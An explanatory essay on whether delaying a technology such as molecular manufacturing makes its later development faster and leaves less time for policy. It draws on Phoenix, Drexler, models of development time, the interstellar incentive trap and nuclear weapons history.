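# Does delaying a powerful technology make its later development faster and leave less time for policy?

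## What is claimed, and where does the argument come from?

Some writers on technology policy hold that delaying work on a powerful technology can make it harder to govern. They argue that the later the work begins, the faster people can finish it, because general knowledge and tools will have improved, and that development that fast leaves governments no time to make wise policy. Advocates of planning for molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products molecule by molecule, put forward the main elements of this argument in the early 2000s. The same reasoning returned years later in the debate over whether to pause AI development.

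The argument depends on a few dates and lengths of time, which an everyday example can help distinguish. Suppose a firm starts building a supermarket in January, and the town will need a pedestrian crossing outside it. January is the **start date**. For a technology, this is when serious, funded work begins, or resumes after a halt. The building work takes twelve months, the **development time**, so the shop opens the following January, the **arrival date**. A technology arrives when a working, consequential version exists. The council needs nine months to approve, pay for and install the crossing. This is the **policy lag**, the time from the event that prompts a policy to a rule or institution that works. **Warning time** runs from when the council has reason to act until the shop opens. If the start of building work prompts the council to act, it has twelve months' warning and finishes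 the crossing three months before the shop opens.

If the firm instead waits a year, prefabricated walls will have come onto the market, and the building will take five months instead of twelve. The walls stand for what the literature calls **enabling technologies**: tools, materials, computing power and knowledge from other fields that make the technology easier to build. The shop still opens later than under the first plan, in June instead of January. But a council that again waits for the diggers has five months for a nine-month job, so shoppers have no crossing until October. The delay hurts only a council that waits for the diggers. One that read the firm's plans at the outset, a year before the diggers came, would have seventeen months.

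### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing would make products using machines that place molecules precisely. Nobody has built such a system. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) uses "atomically precise manufacturing", a newer name, as a rough synonym. The basic machine is the assembler, a self-contained device that could build copies of itself from simple chemicals. A single assembler could make only very small things, so the practical goal is a nanofactory, in which a great many assemblers would each make a tiny block and simple robotics would join the blocks into something large, such as a car or another nanofactory.

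Copying is the feature that matters for timing. Chris Phoenix, director of research at a small volunteer group called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, calculated how copying speed changes with size in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (2005). When a tool shrinks, its mass falls with the cube of its size and its speed of operation rises roughly in proportion, so the rate at which it can produce its own weight grows with the inverse fourth power of its size. A laboratory microscope that sets down ten carbon atoms a second would need millions of times the age of the universe to produce its own weight. A tool a million times smaller would improve that rate by a factor of 10²⁴ and take about 100 seconds, on Phoenix's figures. He also calculated that his more cautious nanofactory design, which like the smaller tool exists only on paper, might build another nanofactory, even one twice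 its size, in less than a day.

### Phoenix's 2003 article

The main early statement of the argument is Phoenix's article for the Federation of American Scientists, *Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning* (2003). He thought molecular manufacturing was inevitable because it would be so useful, above all to armed forces, that somebody would build it, and because it was getting easier to build. Chemists were finding new families of structural molecules, nanometre-scale fabrication and imaging were improving, and growing computer power made it possible to simulate more of the chemistry in advance. He wrote that a successful programme might require billions of dollars and several years in 2003, but that a decade later $100 million might be enough, which many companies and nations could afford. Laboratories around the world would then develop the technology, and control would become almost impossible.

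If "billions" means at least two, the cost falls twentyfold over ten years, or about 26 per cent a year. Phoenix showed no working for either cost estimate. He said the 2003 programme would take several years but gave no duration for the $100 million programme. Cheaper work is often quicker, though a small team can also take longer than a large one. The cost figures therefore support the claim that a late start lets more people build the technology, but only indirectly support the claim that it makes the building faster.

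Phoenix's claim about speed concerns the last stage of development, whenever it comes. He argued that engineers could design a nanofactory before anyone had an assembler to put in it, so building and debugging it might take only a few months. A working nanofactory and its first products might then follow the first assembler in well under a year. The final stages would come "too quickly for solutions to evolve". He based this argument on his own 84-page design study. KurzweilAI's notice *Personal nanofactory design raises prepardness concerns* (2003) quoted him as concluding that large-scale molecular manufacturing could be easier and faster to develop than many people thought.

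James Lewis (2009) pointed out in a journal article that the study does not address how anyone would build the first fabricator, Phoenix's name for the central device in his design. The period of "well under a year" therefore starts from an event that has not happened and excludes the years of work leading up to it. A policymaker watching the laboratories might have far more than a year's notice.

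Phoenix and his colleague Mike Treder expected the pace to stay high after the first nanofactory. In Jamais Cascio's interview *Revolution in a Box* (2006), they explained that hardware engineers spend much of their time compensating for the cost and delay of each prototype. They compared two kinds of computer chip. One person can produce a design for a reprogrammable chip in a week or two, because a mistake costs nothing to correct. A chip with a fixed layout takes a team several months, largely because one error could cost millions of dollars and cause months of delay. A nanofactory would make most hardware resemble the reprogrammable chip, so new weapons could follow one another faster than arms-control negotiators are used to.

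Phoenix contrasted these speeds with the slowness of institutions. He thought that some sort of international administration would probably be necessary, and that designing, funding and creating it might take more than a decade. A few months later, Treder said in a press release, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), that the job might take as long as twenty years at the world level. Neither text gives a precedent for its estimate. Phoenix had little doubt that molecular manufacturing would exist within three decades and thought it could come in as few as ten years. If it came that soon, an administration begun in 2003 would, on either estimate, not have been ready in time.

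### Earlier versions, and an objection

In 1986, Drexler had given a reason to expect a sudden finish. Engineers can design and simulate machines before anyone has the tools to make them. Leonardo da Vinci drew ball bearings, but nobody in his time could make parts hard and precise enough, and they came into use some three hundred years later. Drexler argued that once people expected assemblers, companies and countries would compete to have designs ready. He called this design-ahead, and thought that years of quiet work might turn into hardware with "unprecedented suddenness" when the first assembler ran.

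The stock of waiting designs could therefore grow larger the longer the assembler takes. This resembles Phoenix's point that development gets easier over time, but the cause is different. Drexler's designs come from people already working on the technology's uses, while Phoenix's better microscopes and computers come from other fields. If all work on molecular manufacturing halted, the designs would stop accumulating, but the microscopes and computers would keep improving.

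In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson granted that Drexler argues very carefully that advanced nanotechnology is possible, but found no argument for its sudden arrival beyond the fact that a mature version could do many things quickly. Hanson's example is the jet aircraft. You can't tell how long engineers took to develop it from how fast it can circle the world. Design-ahead is the kind of argument he found missing, but it works best when a whole class of products depends on a single missing tool. If the ability to place molecules improves in steps, and each step has its own saleable products, engineers use up their designs along the way and no large stock accumulates.

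The Center itself tended to describe the technology as developing in steps. Treder (2005), in a release titled *Molecular Manufacturing: Step by Step*, wrote that development could advance incrementally from existing capabilities. Phoenix divided the path into three successive milestones: digital control of precise molecular assembly, systems that can build more such systems, and the joining of their output into large products. He thought laboratories had almost reached the first, which might itself yield sensors and research tools. On such a path, governments would have early results to examine well before development sped up.

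A telling early text is a fictional scenario, one of several in the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future* by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. In it, the public and its representatives take nanotechnology seriously only after researchers have built primitive assemblers. Environmentalists, arms-control groups, unions and threatened industries turn opinion against it, and a few years later legislatures pass laws to suppress it. By then the methods are in the open scientific literature, and the remaining work is mostly design. Computer power keeps growing exponentially during the ban. Governments and extremist groups start secret programmes, and after some quiet years destruction comes from a source nobody was watching.

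The three authors hoped that this story would prove absurd, but it is the closest of the early versions to the argument against delay, since the ban halts open work while the tools improve. It also contains an assumption that Phoenix's article does not spell out, namely that serious debate begins only when the technology is nearly ready. Treder described the consequence in IEET's *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams*, warning that such technologies could develop too rapidly for "reactive policy" to succeed.

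### The argument in premises

None of these writers set the argument out as a chain of steps. Put together from their texts, it runs as follows.

1. Enabling technologies improve whether or not anyone is working on the technology itself.
2. This improvement shortens development time, so a later start date brings faster development.
3. Nobody can make policy for the technology before its start date.
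4. The policy lag is longer than the development time.
5. Therefore delay harms policy: the later the start date, the further behind policy is on the arrival date.

Of the argument's premises, the third is most often left unstated, and the conclusion fails without it. The arrival date is the start date plus the development time. Warning time runs from the moment policymakers have reason to act until the arrival date. If that moment is the start date, warning time equals development time, so anything that shortens development also shortens the warning. If policymakers can act earlier, warning time is longer than development time, and a delay may give them more of it, as it did for the council that read the plans.

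Phoenix cannot have believed the third premise in this strict form, because his article urges governments to plan before development begins. Treder said of the administrative system he wanted, "We don't need it today", but urged people to start on it anyway. Both men feared something weaker, that governments could make policy before the start date but would not. This weaker claim is enough to make delay dangerous. The strict version leaves only one remedy, starting the technology sooner, but the weaker one also allows starting the policy sooner. The Center recommended both, with development going as fast as safety allowed.

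The fourth premise also needs qualifying. On Phoenix's figures, the policy lag was more than a decade and the development time, for a programme begun in 2003, was several years. If policy work could not begin until development did, policy would have been late even without a delay. Postponement would then widen an existing gap, and it would do harm only if a wider gap is worse than a narrow one. Delay makes the difference between success and failure only if the policy lag is longer than the development time with a delay and shorter than the development time without one. In the council example, the lag was nine months and the development times were five and twelve.

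The first, second and fourth premises are empirical. Historians and economists can check whether the tools improved during a pause, whether late projects ran faster, and how long rules took to write. Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, called the time needed to develop the technology a major variable in assessing its risks, and so treated it as something still unknown. The third premise is partly empirical, because we can check whether governments have legislated for things that did not yet exist, but it also involves a judgement about how much rule-makers must know about a technology to write a good rule for it. The conclusion adds a value judgement, that policy in place when the technology arrives is better than policy made afterwards.

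For molecular manufacturing, the first premise was the safest of the four. Phoenix's 2005 list of enabling technologies includes computational chemistry, electron microscopes, scanning probe microscopes and ion etching, all of which have users with no interest in nanofactories. The second premise was stronger because it required better microscopes to shorten the whole path to a working nanofactory, including building the first fabricator, for which nobody had a finished design.

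## Why would a later start make development faster?

A project that starts ten years later benefits from the work other people did in the meantime, which can provide better instruments, lower prices, new knowledge and sometimes finished designs. How much time this saves depends on what would otherwise have delayed the project.

### Better instruments and simulation

In the 1950s, working out the structure of a single protein took many years. Mark Pearson, director of molecular biology at the chemical company Du Pont, was a graduate student then. He recalls the saying "one protein, one career" in another chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, which the Foresight Institute hosts. By about 1990 the job took a year, or a few months in the best cases. A good part of the gain came from researchers finally being able to get enough protein to grow the crystals they needed for X-ray work. If a career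 is forty years, the work became about forty times faster in thirty-five years, so its speed doubled every six or seven years.

An instrument saves the most time when a whole project is stuck without it. In the same chapter, the physicist David Miller describes an advanced chip project at the American firm TRW in the early 1980s. It depended on a German company cooling its glass lenses slowly enough to make them accurate, which the company couldn't do. More engineers at TRW would not have helped. A project in that position barely moves until the tool exists and may then finish quickly, so a team gains little by starting years earlier.

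Simulation saves time by reducing the number of experiments. If a chemist can calculate that nine out of ten candidate molecules will fall apart, they only have to make the tenth. As computers get cheaper and the software more reliable, chemists can rule out more candidates this way. But somebody still has to make the tenth molecule, so simulation shortens the search for a design more than it shortens construction.

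### Cheaper inputs and knowledge from other fields

A reader of Centauri Dreams, a weblog about interstellar flight, recalled running a calculation in 1982 that took a year on a $100,000 machine. The reader's three-year-old home computer, which had cost $400, would have done it in under two hours. This is one anonymous recollection, but by this account the newer computer was 250 times cheaper and more than 4,000 times faster, so the improvement would be large even if the figures were far off.

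The higher speed saves time. The lower price saves time only if the money buys more of something the project was short of. A laboratory that can afford ten microscopes instead of one can run ten experiments at once. But if each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, nine of the microscopes sit unused, and the lower price saves money but no time.

A project that starts later can use knowledge from other fields to skip whole stages of work. The scanning tunnelling microscope, for example, detects single atoms by measuring the tiny current that flows between a sharp needle and a surface. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, submitted their first patent disclosure on it in 1979 and had pictures of individual silicon atoms by 1982. In 1988 IBM researchers in California reported using the microscope to pin a molecule to a chosen spot, and in 1990 another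 group there used it to write "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. By then a firm in Santa Barbara was selling the instrument by mail, with a money-back guarantee of atomic resolution. A team that set out to build an assembler in 1991 could therefore have bought a microscope that a team starting in 1978 would have had to invent.

The Foresight chapter concludes from cases like this that scientists are often too pessimistic about what their own field can achieve, because they can't anticipate the tools that other fields will develop. If that is right, specialists will tend to overestimate development time, especially for projects that start far in the future. However, advocates of nanotechnology wrote the chapter, and specialists also tend to underestimate difficulties they haven't met yet.

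Research in the fields that supply tools for molecular manufacturing continued without much work on the technology itself. GiveWell observed in 2015 that academics paid little explicit attention to molecular manufacturing, while DNA nanotechnology, which uses DNA as a building material, and scanning probe microscopy were active fields. If a technology provided most of the demand for its own tools, delaying it would slow their development too.

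### More teams

Falling costs also let more people try, as Phoenix predicted. The technology arrives when the fastest team finishes, so having more teams makes an early arrival more likely. Suppose each team independently has a one-in-five chance of succeeding within two years. The chance that at least one does is 67 per cent with five teams and 89 per cent with ten. Still, twenty teams don't finish twenty times sooner than one, because each has to go through the same steps.

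In practice, the teams' chances of success would be correlated. They would read the same journals and buy the same instruments, and a chemical reaction that failed in one laboratory would fail in the others. Each additional team would therefore help less than it does in the calculation. Competition would have the opposite effect, because a team that fears losing a race will spend more and copy whatever works for its rivals.

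### Designs made before anyone can build them

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explained how Drexler's design-ahead would save time. They thought an assembler would plausibly take one to two decades to develop, and noted that most estimates ran from one to four decades. They argued that a feasible design would shorten this significantly, even if nobody could build it yet, because engineers could work backwards from it. Engineers would ask what machine could build the design, then what simpler machine could build that one, until they reached something a present-day laboratory could make. Drexler had called this backward chaining, a term from computer science. Having a target lets researchers see which experiments they can skip. Without one, they tend to choose the next step by what looks interesting or fundable, and many of those steps lead nowhere.

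Freitas and Merkle used two historical cases to argue that a design can speed up development even if nobody has the laboratory techniques to build it yet. In 1919, Robert Goddard described how a rocket could carry a small payload to the Moon. In the 1930s and 1940s, engineers proposed crewed Moon rockets with many features that the Apollo programme later adopted. When the political will and the money appeared in the early 1960s, those studies gave decision-makers the confidence to go ahead.

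Their other case is Charles Babbage, who by 1834 had detailed plans for the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer with punched-card input and a memory of a thousand 50-digit numbers. Nobody built it. The Foresight chapter attributes this to the workshops of the time, which could not make parts precisely enough, but Freitas and Merkle think people failed to see what was already available. Telegraph companies were using relays, which are electrically operated switches, by the 1850s, and Konrad Zuse's programmable computer of 1941 ran on about 2,600 of them. In their view, someone could have built a relay computer almost a century earlier.

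Babbage's detailed design existed for a century without making the computer arrive sooner. In 1878 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science examined the plans, found them incomplete, could not estimate the machine's cost and declined to recommend building it. By contrast, a government took Goddard's successors seriously. An existing design seems to save time only when somebody with money takes it seriously and can build it from available parts.

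How much a later start speeds up development also depends on how complete the existing designs are by then. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) gave several feasible solutions to each basic problem of assembler design but never settled on one. The most important design, one for a complete assembler, was therefore still missing twelve years later.

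Having several candidate solutions improves the odds that one of them works. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* contains a calculation for an assembler with five essential subsystems, among them a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall, and ten ways of making each. If every option has an independent 50 per cent chance of working, all ten options for a subsystem fail about once in a thousand times, and the chance that every subsystem has at least one working option is 99.5 per cent. The result depends heavily on the options being independent. If all fifty rely on the same untested chemistry, and that chemistry has an even chance of working, the figure drops to about 50 per cent. Even at 99.5 per cent, the engineers know only that a working combination probably exists, and they may have to test dozens of parts to find it.

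This testing is the weak point in the most extreme version of design-ahead, the "two-week revolution", in which the waiting designs go into production as soon as the first assembler runs and the world changes within a fortnight. Ted Kaehler discussed it in a chapter of *Nanotechnology* (1996), edited by B. C. Crandall, and raised objections about learning and bugs. People have to learn how a new kind of machine behaves, and an untested design will contain mistakes. Some mistakes also tend to go unnoticed until others are fixed, because a machine that jams at the first step can't be tested on the tenth. If a design has fifty faults that appear one at a time, and each takes a day to find and fix, debugging lasts seven weeks however fast the factory runs. Even Phoenix allowed a few months for building and debugging.

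### A model of development time

A short formula shows how these mechanisms combine. Let W be the work that remains and R the effort that goes into it, measured so that W/R is the number of years the project would take if tools never improved. Let g be the rate at which tools improve, and s the start date in years from now. At any time t the project gets through work at the rate Re^(gt), because the same effort achieves more with better tools. It finishes when the work done since the start date adds up to W. Solving for the development time D gives:

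D = (1/g) ln(1 + gWe^(−gs)/R)

Better instruments, faster simulation and a steady flow of knowledge from other fields raise g. Extra money or staff raises R. Finished designs, and discoveries that make whole stages unnecessary, reduce W.

Suppose that tools double in power every two years, which makes g about 0.35, and that the project would take 20 years with today's tools. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for a nanofactory.

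| Start date (years from now) | Development time (years) | Arrival date (years from now) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 10.6 |
| 15 | 0.11 | 15.1 |

A project that starts today takes six years instead of twenty because its tools improve while it runs. Starting in year 5 cuts development time to 2.3 years, and starting in year 10 cuts it to about seven months. After a fifteen-year delay, development takes around forty days.

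Each further delay shortens development time but never makes the technology arrive earlier. This is true regardless of the particular numbers, because from year 5 onwards a project that began today has the same tools and effort as one that begins in year 5, plus five years of completed work. The later project can narrow the gap but not close it. In this example, a five-year head start shrinks to a lead of about sixteen months.

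The first year of delay postpones arrival by less than two months, from 5.98 to 6.12 years from now. A project that starts today does only 6 per cent of the work in its first year, because its tools are still poor. By the end its tools are about eight times better, and it does half of all the work in the last twenty months. A project that skips the first year has to make up that 6 per cent at the end, when the work goes quickly.

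Later years of delay postpone arrival by more than earlier ones. Waiting from year 10 to year 11 pushes arrival back by about ten months, because the project is by then so short that better tools can save little more time. A short further delay postpones arrival by a fraction e^(−gD) of its length, which is the quality of the tools at the project's start divided by their quality at its finish. Delay therefore postpones arrival only a little when the project ahead is long and tools are improving fast.

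The results depend heavily on how fast tools improve. If tools double every seven years, closer to the pace Pearson described for proteins, the same project takes 11 years when started today. A five-year delay shortens development to 8 years, a much smaller reduction than the fall from 6.0 to 2.3 years, and the technology arrives two years later than it would have without the delay.

Design-ahead shortens development without delaying its start. If designers have already done half the work by the time a project starts today, development takes 4.3 years. Waiting two years also cuts development to 4.3 years, as the table shows, but the technology then arrives 6.3 years from now instead of 4.3.

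With enough extra effort, a project that starts later can finish first. A project that starts in year 5 with a little over three times the effort finishes at the same time as one that starts today. Phoenix's falling costs could produce such an increase if they attracted richer or more determined backers. But the comparison is fair only if the early project could not have grown with the field and attracted the same backers in year 5.

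### When a project cannot change its tools

In this model, a later start never makes the technology arrive earlier, because the project can adopt better tools as they appear. Some projects must keep the tools they start with, and those can finish earlier by waiting.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked this out for astronomers with a fixed budget who buy one computer and run one long calculation on it. A footnote says that the paper took two days to write. They assumed Moore's law in the form that computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that takes N months on today's computer then takes N × 2^(−s/18) months on a computer bought s months from now, and the astronomers have their answer after

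s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Waiting one more month delays the start by a month, but it also shortens the calculation, because the computer the astronomers eventually buy will be faster. A speed that doubles every 18 months grows at a rate of (ln 2)/18, or 3.85 per cent a month, so a short wait removes 3.85 per cent of the calculation's length for each month it lasts. Waiting saves time only if that 3.85 per cent is more than a month, which is true when the calculation's length, N, is greater than 18/ln 2, or 26 months. Astronomers with a longer calculation than that should wait until it has shrunk to 26 months, and the others should start at once.

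A calculation that would take 41.2 months if started today, for example, would take 26 months if started a year later. Astronomers who wait the year would finish about 38 months from now, 3.25 months sooner than if they had started immediately. A 40-month calculation could start 25 months late and still finish at about the same time.

The threshold depends on the doubling time in Moore's law. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation and warns that the law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, expected growth to continue, but with increasingly long doubling times. If doubling took three years, the threshold would be 52 months, and fewer calculations would justify waiting.

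The pattern is very different if the twenty-year project in the table must keep the tools it starts with. If it starts today, the technology arrives in 20 years. If it starts in year 5, the work takes 3.5 years and the technology arrives after 8.5, so a five-year delay makes it arrive more than eleven years earlier. The technology arrives earliest if the project starts about 5.6 years from now, and waiting longer than that delays it. Projects started in year 10 take about the same time whether or not they can upgrade their tools, because the work ends before the tools improve much.

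Interstellar travel raises the same problem on a much longer scale, since a crew can't fit a better engine halfway to a star. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) asked when a crew should leave for Barnard's Star, which is six light years away and would take 12,000 years to reach at 150 kilometres a second. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, Kennedy supposed that the attainable speed doubles every hundred years, so that travellers who wait 690 years can make the journey in 100. In lines that Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) reproduces, Kennedy put the best departure slightly earlier, about 635 years ahead, with a journey of 145 years. The astronomers' rule gives almost the same journey time, since a hundred years divided by ln 2 is 144.

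Accounts of Kennedy's result differ on one number. Kennedy gave the growth rate as about 1.4 per cent a year, which doubles a quantity in fifty years. If this is growth in energy, speed doubles in a hundred years, because doubling a ship's speed takes four times the energy. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) treated it as growth in speed and reported a minimum of 712 years.

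Kennedy called the temptation to keep waiting the incentive trap. Travellers fear being overtaken, as in A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus" (1944), where a crew spends 500 years travelling to Alpha Centauri and finds it already settled by people who left later. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) states this as a general postulate that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will arrive first, but accepts Kennedy's demonstration that this eventually stops being true. Once the journey is short enough, no later ship can make up the time it spent waiting.

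Heller calculated that point on the assumption that speeds follow the historical record. From an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe, top speeds doubled about every 15 years, which puts the point at a travel time of 15/ln 2, or 21.6 years. If travellers could reach a star in less time than that, they should leave now, however far away it is. If the trip would take 100 years today, they should wait 33 years and would arrive about 55 years from now. Heller did not claim that speeds would keep growing at this rate, and they cannot exceed the speed of light.

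Most programmes to develop a technology fall somewhere between the two cases. A laboratory replaces its computers every few years and can buy a new microscope when one comes out, so the first model fits much of its work. A project that relies on a large purpose-built machine is tied to the technology available when the builders settled the design. Even the astronomers could have bought a cheap computer at once and a better one later. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on calculating the vibrations of stars, describes a parallel computer that quickly became outdated. Shortly after the team finished building it, processor speeds had quadrupled, and a new machine with only 16 processors could have matched it.

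Whether teams can upgrade as they go matters most in a race. A late starter with the same resources never overtakes the leader if they can, but a team that leaves too early may finish last if they can't. Kennedy gave this risk as a reason for rival expeditions to do the calculation, in a comment on the Centauri Dreams article. When teams can't upgrade, an enforced delay could bring the arrival date forward, but only if the premature project would have used up the money for a better one.

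## When does waiting not speed up development?

The model of development time assumes that tools double in power every two years whatever happens to the project. This is reasonable for computers, because banks and film studios buy them too. But some projects need equipment that nobody else wants, or skills that people learn only by doing the work, and waiting may not improve either.

### Tools that come from the field itself

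The first atomic bomb project had to make much of its own equipment. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), examines what building a bomb requires, using histories of the weapons programmes and interviews with nearly fifty people from the weapons laboratories.

Staff at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb, had expected to buy a gun from the military that would fire one piece of uranium into another. No existing gun was both fast enough and small and light enough for a bomber, so they designed one. The plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a metal core, needed new ways of recording what happened inside a test implosion, and high explosives shaped more precisely than any earlier use had required. A project that had waited ten years would probably have found few of these things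 on sale, because nobody else had much reason to make them.

Later nuclear weapons programmes could buy far more than early ones. Before 1991 Iraq bought vacuum furnaces for casting uranium, a press suitable for shaping explosives and high-speed cameras for studying implosions, mostly from Western companies. But some of the tools on sale by then existed because of earlier weapons work. Firms sold programs derived from the weapons laboratories' software, and the laboratories had been important customers for supercomputers. Iraq benefited from starting after other countries had, and there would have been less to buy if every country had waited.

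Expectations can also speed up or slow down technical progress. MacKenzie describes Moore's law as partly self-fulfilling, because chip makers plan their research and investment around it. Under a long ban, instrument makers might stop developing specialized tools because they expect no customers.

A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, expected that many technologies would not build up a hardware overhang, a stock of unused hardware that would allow a sudden advance once a limit ends. The commenter reasoned that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself. Molecular manufacturing is a mixed case because its microscopes have other users, but a reliable method of adding atoms one by one to a growing machine part might interest few people outside the field.

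### Skill that people lose in a halt

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* repeats MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can copy it and keep it in a library through a long halt. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is knowledge that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. It passes from person to person, so it can disappear when the last practitioners retire.

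The physicists who planned Los Alamos greatly underestimated the practical work. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

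Countries that already had the design still needed years to build the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and Soviet spy, gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain could call on more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, but its copy took five years and had a different core. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

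These dates are weak evidence about skill, because both countries also had to build the industry that makes plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. They also found signs that tacit knowledge matters less for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Three of the four countries that took this step after the United States did so faster.

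Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American government experiment that suggests the opposite. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about the inside of a nuclear weapon to design one from unclassified information, and they succeeded. But a design is the part that people can write down, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble afterwards, in making the parts. Mackenzie and Spinardi did accept, in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

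No country has yet halted nuclear weapons work for two generations and then resumed it, so we can only infer how a long halt would affect these skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that about two generations without design or production might be enough to lose them. Later designers would then have to reinvent the bomb, and relearning a lost skill is not necessarily easier than learning it the first time. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats this loss as a way for governments to make disarmament harder to reverse. A country restarting after such a halt would at least know that the bomb had worked, and it could concentrate on a single method instead of pursuing several at once, as the Americans had.

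If nobody has ever worked on a technology, a delay can't cause anyone to lose skill at building it, but its builders still have to learn that skill after work begins.

### Steps that take a fixed time

Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needs five years to become useful and may need ten to be fully trained. Computers had improved enormously since the 1940s but had not removed the need for this apprenticeship. One designer had tried to write the knowledge down in a classified textbook and given up. The designers had reasons to stress their own judgement, since some were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and most had worked on sophisticated weapons, which leave less room for error than simple ones. But neither colleagues who favoured the ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied that judgement mattered.

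Other steps are slow for physical reasons. If a customer wants to know whether a seal will last five years, the surest test takes five years. Engineers can heat the seal to age it faster, but then they have to assume that heat does the same damage as time.

A fixed step sets a lower limit on development time only if nobody can complete it before the start date. Training is one step that people can sometimes complete early, in a neighbouring field. The nuclear power industry, for example, teaches engineers to handle and machine fissile materials and calculate how neutrons behave in them, so a country with reactors has already trained some of the people it would need to build a bomb. A ban on weapons work alone would not stop that training.

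### Does research get harder?

Tools might also improve more slowly because the easy discoveries come first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes their interpretation, gives more of their results. Chip density grew by a steady 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year. Crop yields grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose sixfold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the American economy, research effort has grown twentyfold since the 1930s, yet productivity has grown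 more slowly. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study that extended the finding beyond the United States.

Falling research productivity slows the improvement of tools only if their makers stop adding researchers. Chip density kept growing at the same rate even as research productivity fell. A project that waits for better tools benefits from them regardless of how many researchers it took to make them.

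We can estimate the effect of a fixed workforce from chips, where research productivity fell about one-fifth as fast as density rose. If the same ratio applies to the tools in the basic model's twenty-year project, and the number of researchers improving them stays fixed from today, the tools become 14 times better over ten years instead of 32 times. A project that starts today then takes 6.5 years instead of 6.0, and one that starts in year 10 takes 1.3 years instead of 0.57. Waiting still speeds up development a lot, but less than in the basic model.

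Several economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* contains the objection that constant percentage growth is an odd standard, since each doubling of chip density now adds far more transistors than a doubling did in the 1970s. But percentage growth is the right measure for development time, because doubling a tool's power halves the time a task takes, however powerful the tool was before.

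Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. In 45 years of data on American firms, they found that patents per unit of research spending had risen. According to Asterisk's account of an earlier version, the same was true of breakthrough patents, defined as those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Growth that patents don't explain had declined. Asterisk's explanation is that productive firms now win customers from weaker ones less easily. If so, waiting could speed up later development less than the patent counts suggest, because a laboratory can't use an improved microscope that no firm has brought to market.

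*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and finds that the returns to research rose sharply, but that new inventions also went out of date faster. That would suit a late starter, who wants only the newest tools. The paper also acknowledges, in a passage that himaginary (2025) quotes in *研究開発の収益の上昇*, that narrow fields can run out of good ideas, and gives the slowing growth in transistors per chip as an example. A project that relies on a tool from such a field could wait a long time for little improvement, even if research as a whole is as productive as ever.

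### Adding these limits to the model

Let f be the share of tool growth that continues during a delay of s years, and M the shortest time in which anyone could finish the project, however good the tools. If tools improve at the full rate again once work starts, development time is

D = (1/g) ln(1 + gWe^(−fgs)/R), or M if that is longer.

For the twenty-year project, with no fixed minimum, a ten-year delay has these effects:

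| Share of tool growth that continues | Development time (years) | Arrival date (years from now) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.57 | 10.6 |
| Three-quarters | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| Half | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| A quarter | 3.9 | 13.9 |
| None | 6.0 | 16.0 |

Losing a quarter of tool growth doubles development time, from seven months to fourteen. If tools stop improving, the project takes six years, the same as without the delay, and the technology arrives exactly ten years later. A government that waits for work to start before acting then has as much warning as it would have had without the delay. The argument against delay doesn't apply in this case because it depends on development speeding up.

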